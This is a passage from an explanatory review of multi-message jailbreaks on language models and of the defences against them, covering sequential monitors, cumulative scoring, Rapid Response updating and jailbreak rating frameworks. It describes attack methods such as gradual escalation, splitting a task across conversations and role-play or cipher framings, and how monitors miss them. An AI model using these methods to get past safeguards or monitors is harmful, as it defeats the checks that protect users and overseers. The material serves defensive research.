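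Outsiders have few ways to check such assessments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June retraining and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. UK AISI's access has varied. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first Anthropic release that the institute did not help test beforehand. The institute was again among the outside testers for the model behind Fable 5.2, but a test of the underlying model does not necessarily cover the classifiers around it.

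## Jailbreaks spread over several messages

Most of the detectors described so far check a single message, or a message together with its answer. An attacker can spread a harmful request over a conversation so that no single message justifies an alarm. Similarly, someone planning a surprise party might ask one friend about the guest's schedule and another about a spare key, and neither friend could guess the plan from the question they were asked.

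### Gradual escalation and decomposition

In gradual escalation, the user starts with a general question and asks for slightly more each time. Later messages can refer back to the model's own answers, so the user may never have to state the harmful request. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft said Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, had a language model run Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals. The attack succeeded on 149, using about three user messages on average, and the other 51 attempts ended in technical errors. In the successful conversations, the user messages stayed formal and neutral, and the harmful content usually appeared only in the model's answer.

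In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent parts that together achieve the goal although none of them does so alone (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026). If the parts don't depend on each other, the attacker can put them in separate conversations. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the test tasks by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by handing disguised parts to several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. In a separate test within one conversation, it solved 64% when it chose each part based on earlier answers and 28% when it fixed the parts in advance.

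Escalation and decomposition attacks require different detectors. Escalation usually ends in a harmful answer, which a filter on the model's answers may catch. In a decomposition attack, each answer may be harmless on its own, so a detector has to combine several of them to find the harm.

### The human study of 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of automated attacks and human conversations. Scale AI employed the testers, most of whom had already tested at least three leading language models before release. They used an ordinary chat window to try to get models to answer 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each and without knowing what the others had tried. A success counted only if both a human reviewer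 and GPT-4o confirmed it.

All four defences were modified versions of Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model against perturbed activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. For comparison, Li and colleagues used six automated attacks that send a single message, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR.

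| Defence | Requests answered after any of the automated attacks | Requests answered in human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

The ranking changed as well as the level. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, but people broke it more often.

The gap has more than one cause, because the human attackers could also send several messages, which the automated ones could not. About 92% of the human attackers' successes on HarmBench took more than one message, but nobody checked how many would have worked in one. Li and colleagues suggest limiting human testers to a single message to find out. The study included no perplexity filter or guard model, so it measured what the models refuse rather than what a detector would flag.

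They published the successful attacks as a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, without the models' answers. The testers labelled each conversation with its main tactic. By Sheta and Masoudi's count, only 109 of the 537 mainly use a series of messages that each seem harmless in isolation. In another 156, the testers hide the request in symbols, synonyms or irrelevant text, and in 146 they ask for what they want directly. A detector that reads one message at a time may therefore do well on this dataset and still miss attacks spread over several harmless-looking messages.

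### Newer models and defences

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed the human conversations on newer models. With Llama Guard as the judge, 40% of attempts succeeded against both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 70% and 68% succeeded. On a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard instead gave the higher rate, 29% compared with 5%. The measured success rate therefore depends at least as much on the choice of judge as on the choice of model. A replay sends the same messages whatever the model answers, so a live attacker would probably do better.

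There is little evidence on the strongest models. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five automated conversations with each of three models. The attacker jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 once each. Two successes out of five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 77%. Three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first message, so only the one against GPT-5.2 took more than one message. In its September system card, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in tests with several messages, though it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

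Training a model on whole conversations helps it resist multi-message attacks. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about where a conversation is heading, using about 4,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless dialogues. Across seven sets of multi-message attacks, the average success rate was 14.5% against the trained model, compared with 31.4% against the best rival defence and 74.9% against the undefended model. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on benchmarks designed to provoke needless refusals.

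### Sequential monitors

A sequential monitor is a separate model that rereads the conversation after each new message and decides whether to let it continue. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed this defence against decomposition attacks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their benchmark, DecomposedHarm, splits harmful tasks for AI agents into innocent-looking parts, with people checking the results. A label marks the part at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and the monitor gets credit for any flag at or before that point. Pratap and colleagues cite a defence success rate of 93% for the monitor on this benchmark.

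A later test supports that figure. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless task lists from DecomposedHarm, most with about seven parts, and had Gemma 4 carry them out as the agent. They also used Gemma as the monitor, allowing false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations. Monitors using two prompts from the 2025 work caught 94% and 95% of the attacks. Their own sequential monitor caught 95.6%, compared with 78.4% for a monitor that read only the agent's latest message.

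The timing of the flags was much worse. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window as the time from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. Their sequential monitor raised its first flag inside this window in at most 17% of attacks, and nearly all its other flags came too early. Having the monitor assess the agent's actions instead of the requests taken together raised that share to 43% and hardly changed the detection rate.

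Many of the early flags fell on preparations for the harmful act, so an early flag is not always a mistake. But it means stopping an agent that has not yet done anything wrong. A benchmark that gives full credit for early flags can't distinguish a monitor that detects the harm from one that raises a flag at the start.

### Adding up weak evidence

Instead of judging the whole conversation afresh, a monitor can score each message and keep a running total. The standard method is the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule, which dates from 1954:

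G = max(0, previous G + new evidence).

G starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, here 2.

| Message | Evidence in conversation A | G | Evidence in conversation B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.4 (alarm) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Conversation A triggers the alarm at the third message, although none of its messages would reach the threshold alone. Conversation B never triggers the alarm, but it might be either a harmless chat or an attack whose messages look so harmless that their scores add up to almost nothing.

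A message counts as negative evidence when it is more typical of harmless conversations than of attacks. The max(0, …) keeps the total from falling below zero. Without it, an attacker could start with fifty friendly messages scoring −0.3 each, bringing the total to −15, and then send suspicious messages adding up to 15 before the total got back to zero.

If ordinary messages score slightly above zero, the total rises in every long conversation. At 0.2 per message, a harmless chat reaches the threshold at the tenth message. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the average score of harmless conversations from each new score before adding it to the total. Its scores come from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. When the total is high but still below the threshold, a small network simulates how the conversation might continue with hostile messages and with harmless ones,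 and a large difference between the two triggers an early alarm.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes another monitor that combines evidence over time, and compares it with SafeDream and with guards that read each message separately. The table gives the detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate, on two sets of multi-message attacks.

| Detector | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| R2-Guard (single messages) | 61% / 17% | 54% / 14% |
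| SelfDefend (single messages) | 68% / 12% | 59% / 24% |
| SafeDream | 92% / 7% | 90% / 8% |
| SpecGuard | 98% / 7% | 91% / 4% |

In Yan and colleagues' tests, SafeDream on average raised its alarm about one message before the model complied, while the single-message guards on average raised theirs after. But they trained and tested SafeDream on different parts of the same datasets, so its lead may shrink on unfamiliar attacks.

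### The audit's conversations

Pratap and colleagues included a sequential monitor in their audit of six defences and got a far worse result. They ran 1,000 four-message decomposition attacks on each of six models. The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak (12.1%). It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), which the audit counts as false alarms.

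This does not refute the 93% figure, because Pratap and colleagues tested a different monitor on different attacks. The 2025 work doesn't specify a rule for adding up evidence, so they supplied the cumulative rule. Half of their records used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, and they published only the pooled result. A keyword scorer will miss a polite paraphrase almost by definition. Their attacks also drew on public persona and role-play prompts, whose individual messages they consider less suspicious than those in DecomposedHarm's tasks.

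Pooling can't explain the whole gap. If the successful jailbreaks were split evenly between the two scorers and the keyword scorer caught none, the language model would still have caught only 306 of 1,263, or about 24%. This suggests that the cumulative rule had too little evidence.

The 15.1% false-alarm rate is also a poor guide to how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users, because the 3,474 conversations behind it seem to be failed attacks. Some of the 523 false alarms may even have prevented jailbreaks. If an alarm ended the conversation, an attack that the monitor stopped in time would count as "not jailbroken" and the alarm as false. Counting all 523 as prevented jailbreaks would raise the detection rate to 829 of 3,049, or 27%.

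The figures for each model are weak evidence of this. If the monitor had flagged the same share of each model's conversations at random, it would have caught about 362 of the successful jailbreaks. It caught 306, a shortfall too large to be chance if the conversations were independent. This could happen if alarms cut attacks short, or if the monitor tended to flag blunt attacks that the model also recognises and refuses. Running the 2025 monitor on the audit's conversations, and reporting the two scorers separately, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

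### When more history makes detection worse

Giving a detector more of the conversation doesn't always help. Sheta and Masoudi applied GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, to the human conversations from Scale AI and 2,000 real chats of similar length. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message separately and taking the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81, while scoring all the user's messages together gave 0.74. At a false-positive rate of 10%, separate scoring had a detection rate of 51%, compared with 32% for scoring them together. They think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the suspicious one. Separate scoring worked best even for the 109 conversations built from apparently harmless steps, so some step in them evidently still stood out.

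GradSafe failed to detect the successful Crescendo attacks in any setting. Its AUROC was 0.50 on single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 on groups of three, where it usually rated the attacks as safer than real chats. It saw only the user's messages in these tests, so it could not use the harmful answers. On Qwen2.5 7B, using the whole history worked best, but no setting exceeded an AUROC of 0.59, even on the human conversations.

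A detector built differently can benefit from seeing earlier messages. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a detector that scores each user message alone with the same detector reading all the user's messages so far. With the earlier messages included, the false-positive rate fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of missed attacks fell from 6% to 4%. A false-positive rate of 22% would still be far too high for a public service. Judging by the percentages, the test set was also small, with only 82 harmless and 142 harmful conversations.

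### False alarms and privacy

Each message a monitor checks adds a chance of a false alarm, as the extra checks in Erase-and-Check do, so the risk grows with the length of the conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore set the threshold on whole conversations. For an average false-alarm rate of at most ε, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

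(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

on n harmless calibration conversations. With 99 conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag four. This simple method did about as well as more elaborate statistical tests and raised its alarms earlier. It can't improve the scores themselves, though. With Llama Guard supplying them, every monitor missed more than a fifth of the harmful conversations in a set of human attacks.

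The guarantee also requires calibration conversations that resemble real ones. Sheta and Masoudi chose a threshold using machine-written chats about topics like cooking and travel. It flagged 9% of those chats but 91% of real ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a conversational-risk detector flagged 12% or 20% of about 1,000 ordinary chats, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set its threshold. The researchers had already removed chats containing known unsafe keywords.

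Longer histories also take more computing. A monitor that reads 20 messages of 200 tokens once processes 4,000 tokens, but one that rereads the conversation from the start after every message processes 42,000, unless it can reuse earlier work. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reduces this computation by compressing each message into a short representation and analysing those representations. The detector, built at the security company Zscaler, had an F1 score of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations and half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7.

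The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. In one of their tests, the agent refused as soon as a request would have led it to do something harmful, but on most models the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. If a person reviews a flagged conversation, they may read everything the user wrote earlier, including material unrelated to the flag.

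A running total is less intrusive than keeping the text, because the service needs to store only one number per conversation. But when a later message changes the meaning of an earlier one, the monitor needs the text to reassess it. If an attacker spreads the parts over several conversations or accounts, the company would have to link those records to catch the attack, which would mean linking the records of its many harmless users too.

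## Updating a detector after a new jailbreak appears

The defences described so far try to recognise an attack the first time someone uses it. A developer can instead accept that some new jailbreaks will work, look for them in past conversations, and block the copies. This suits shared templates, because many people paste the same text and the developer gets many chances to notice it. Suppose a review catches 5% of successful jailbreaks. If a template succeeds 100 times, and the review's misses are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

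1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If someone successfully uses a private jailbreak three times, the chance is only 14%. The first figure is somewhat optimistic because a review that misses a template once will probably miss it again.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, turned this idea into a procedure. They doubted that any fixed defence would last, because people had publicly broken even strong ones within hours of release. Their best version has four steps:

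1. Observe one or a few successful jailbreaks of a new kind.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy of each example and write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation and made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
3. Fine-tune a guard model on these jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless messages from WildChat.
4. Reset the guard's threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless messages in the training data as it did before.

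The second step, proliferation, helps the guard learn the attack's general form. From a single role-play about burglary, it might learn to react to burglary, whereas a thousand role-plays about different crimes share the role-play format. An average of 12% of attacks succeeded against the guard fine-tuned without proliferation, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 proliferation attempts. The variants didn't have to be perfect. One that Peng and colleagues print as a good example concerns a different harm from the one they had assigned.

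The procedure was tested on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2 screening the prompts. The benchmark has six kinds of attack, each in an original and an altered version. The guard learned only from the originals, and the test used different harmful requests.

| Attack | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model rewrites the prompt until it works | Also uses translation and misspellings |
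| ReNeLLM | Request placed in a table or program to complete | Request placed in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Adds another instruction that encourages compliance |
| Many-shot | Many invented examples of harmful answers | More examples |
| Crescendo | Gradual escalation over several messages | The user's messages are in code |
| Cipher | Simple encodings | Morse code |

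After the guard learned from one example of each attack, the success rate fell by 99.6% for the original versions (more than 240-fold) and by 93.6% for the altered ones (more than 15-fold). Peng and colleagues also tried four other ways of using the examples, such as having a language model write text patterns to search for. These patterns cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on the altered ones.

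The benchmark is a reasonable test for human-written jailbreaks because none of the six attacks leaves a gibberish suffix and several are fixed methods that a person can apply by hand. But Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, and they acknowledge that attackers who know the procedure may find ways to exploit it. Nobody tested this by revising attacks against the updated guard until one worked. Every attack in the test was also related to one the guard had seen, so the results don't cover completely new kinds of attack.

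All five methods raised the refusal rate on WildChat, apparently by a small amount, and fine-tuning raised it least. But this was an easy test because the guard had trained on WildChat messages, which Peng and colleagues think partly explains the result. Filters had also removed inappropriate messages from the data, so it probably contained few harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. A guard that flagged every use of a role-play template, even to ask for a pancake recipe, could still have done well.

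### Tactics from real conversations

Proliferation produces close variants of an attack the developer has already found. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a broader source of training data, the jailbreaks that ordinary users wrote in two large collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged and kept the prompts, about 16,850 in total, that drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training.

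The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separating each request from its framing and listing the tactics used, including any outside the original 35. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. The less familiar tactics included hiding a request in humour and opening with a content warning.

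By comparison, a collection of 666 DAN-style templates yielded 510 clusters, and 400 PAIR prompts yielded 162. Part of this difference is due to sample size, since there were 25 times as many real prompts as DAN-style templates. The templates used slightly more tactics each than the real prompts (6.6 compared with 6.3). A more informative comparison is with existing public safety-training data, where prompts sampled from three datasets used only about two tactics each.

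The researchers then had language models apply random combinations of tactics to harmful requests. Against GPT-4, this method found a successful attack for about 80% of requests, close to PAIR's 79%. It was better at finding several different attacks on the same request. Its success rate at finding one, two, three, four or five distinct attacks within 30 attempts averaged 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR. This variety helps defenders, because a guard trained on many versions of one trick may learn to detect only that trick.

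The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. The Rapid Response test probably lacked prompts of this last kind. Chat models trained on more of the data gradually became more resistant to both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and their general ability, measured on more than 15 other tasks, did not fall. Training on plain harmful requests or jailbreaks alone helped with both, but a mixture worked best. These experiments tested what a model refuses, so they are indirect evidence about detectors.

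The collection also lacks any jailbreak that the tools used to build it missed, such as one where the moderation service flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

Updating would be a temporary measure if someone could eventually write a complete set of guardrails. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that nobody can. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. The argument has six steps:

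1. A policy forbids certain prompts, and guardrails enforce it by computation. Vassilev models them as a checker, which confirms a statement if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify.
2. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.
3. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts are therefore "complex", meaning that no program of n bits or fewer outputs them.
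4. Suppose the checker could confirm that some forbidden prompt is complex. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the program is only about 10,020 bits long.
5. A program shorter than n bits would then have output a prompt that no such program can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm that a forbidden prompt is complex, although infinitely many are.
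6. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The first five steps closely follow a 1974 proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but they don't imply the sixth. The checker can't confirm a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing this length. Vassilev also takes the prompts in the proof from the set that the policy blocks, so by definition they do not get through.

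The proof also has simple counterexamples. A guardrail that blocks every prompt, or one that allows only a hundred approved questions, lets no jailbreak through. Both would make a chatbot nearly useless, but the proof has no premise that the system must be useful, and it would need one to be convincing.

Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so Vassilev gives a second proof for a finite set of prompts. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt. None of these prompts is complex, so the checker is right never to confirm that one is, but Vassilev counts the lack of confirmation as a limitation too.

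The conclusion may well be true even though the proof doesn't establish it. Vassilev also argues informally that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to cover. A historian, a student of cryptography and a thief, for instance, might all ask how people break bank encryption. He adds that models now accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one. These arguments, and the many defences that attackers have broken, are better reasons than the theorem to expect further jailbreaks.

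Even a valid proof that some prompt gets through would not show how hard that prompt is to find or how much harm the answer could do. A detector might stop all but one in a million attempts and still fail to meet Vassilev's standard. He points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts.

### Making attacks too expensive

NIST set out Vassilev's three-part practical proposal in a June 2026 announcement. Testers would keep searching for new jailbreaks, developers would keep updating the guardrails, and organisations would prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have.

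For an attacker motivated by money, the cost only has to exceed the return. Suppose a jailbreak costs c to find, earns v per day and works for d days before the developer blocks it. It pays off only if

v × d > c.

A jailbreak that costs $1,000 and earns $200 a day has to work for more than five days to make a profit. The developer can discourage attackers who want to make money by making jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them sooner. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who needs a single dangerous answer and will spend whatever they have to get it.

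The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated c for four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI reports the cost for those models as more than $14,200.

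That last figure applies only to this search, which used a basic set of known techniques. A better method might find a jailbreak for less. The low figures are more informative, because they show that anyone with similar tools could succeed cheaply. FAR.AI found 448 different universal jailbreaks on Grok, so blocking them one at a time would achieve little. An update has to block many related jailbreaks at once, which is the aim of Rapid Response. Even then, one company's updates may only lead attackers to switch to a less protected model, if it is capable enough for their purpose.

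### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

A developer who receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so developers can't use it to rank those that help with biological weapons.

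The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | About the same abilities as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
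| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little capability if the attacker can already buy that service on the black market.

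A rating can fall over time because it compares the jailbreak with existing tools. In a similar draft from July 2026, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today it would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic's draft also lets reviewers raise a final rating, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but not lower it.

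Under the Forum's framework, a public role-play template would probably score 3 for ease of discovery and high for ease of deployment, because people only have to paste it. It would get a low rating if it unlocked nothing new. The framework can therefore rate human-written jailbreaks by their results, regardless of wording. By contrast, 0DIN's scoring system leaves out role-play attacks because they vary too much to score rigorously.

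A jailbreak that takes an expert months to find scores low for ease of discovery, even though the few people who can find it may be the most dangerous. The Forum may still adjust such trade-offs, since it is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, and it advises against relying on the ratings before then.

### Unseen jailbreaks and side effects

Rapid Response assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. This is easier than stopping the answer in time, because a slower model or a person can check it. But if the later check misses the same role-plays as the guard, the developer has no example to learn from. The first successful users also keep their answers, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, the approach suits harms that require a long series of answers better than harms that require only one.

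It also works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use much the same methods as attackers. These people still need somewhere to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a reporting programme, but only for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum also has a system for its member companies to share information about threats. Neither will reveal a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret and uses too rarely to be noticed.

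An update can also make a detector worse at something else. Adding examples of one optimised attack to MTK's references reduced its detection of other attacks. When Anthropic retrained its classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found, false alarms in routine programming rose. Peng and colleagues trained their guard on all six attacks together, so they didn't test whether training it on a seventh later would weaken its detection of the first six.

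The simplest update against false pretexts is to block the activity whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic does this with penetration testing on Fable 5. It plans to keep blocking these requests, including those from genuine testers, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

Once a developer has trained a guard on a jailbreak, the guard may catch that jailbreak only because it has memorised it. To find out whether the update has helped, the developer needs to test the guard on altered versions of the jailbreak that it has never seen, older attacks that it used to catch, and harmless requests written in the same template.
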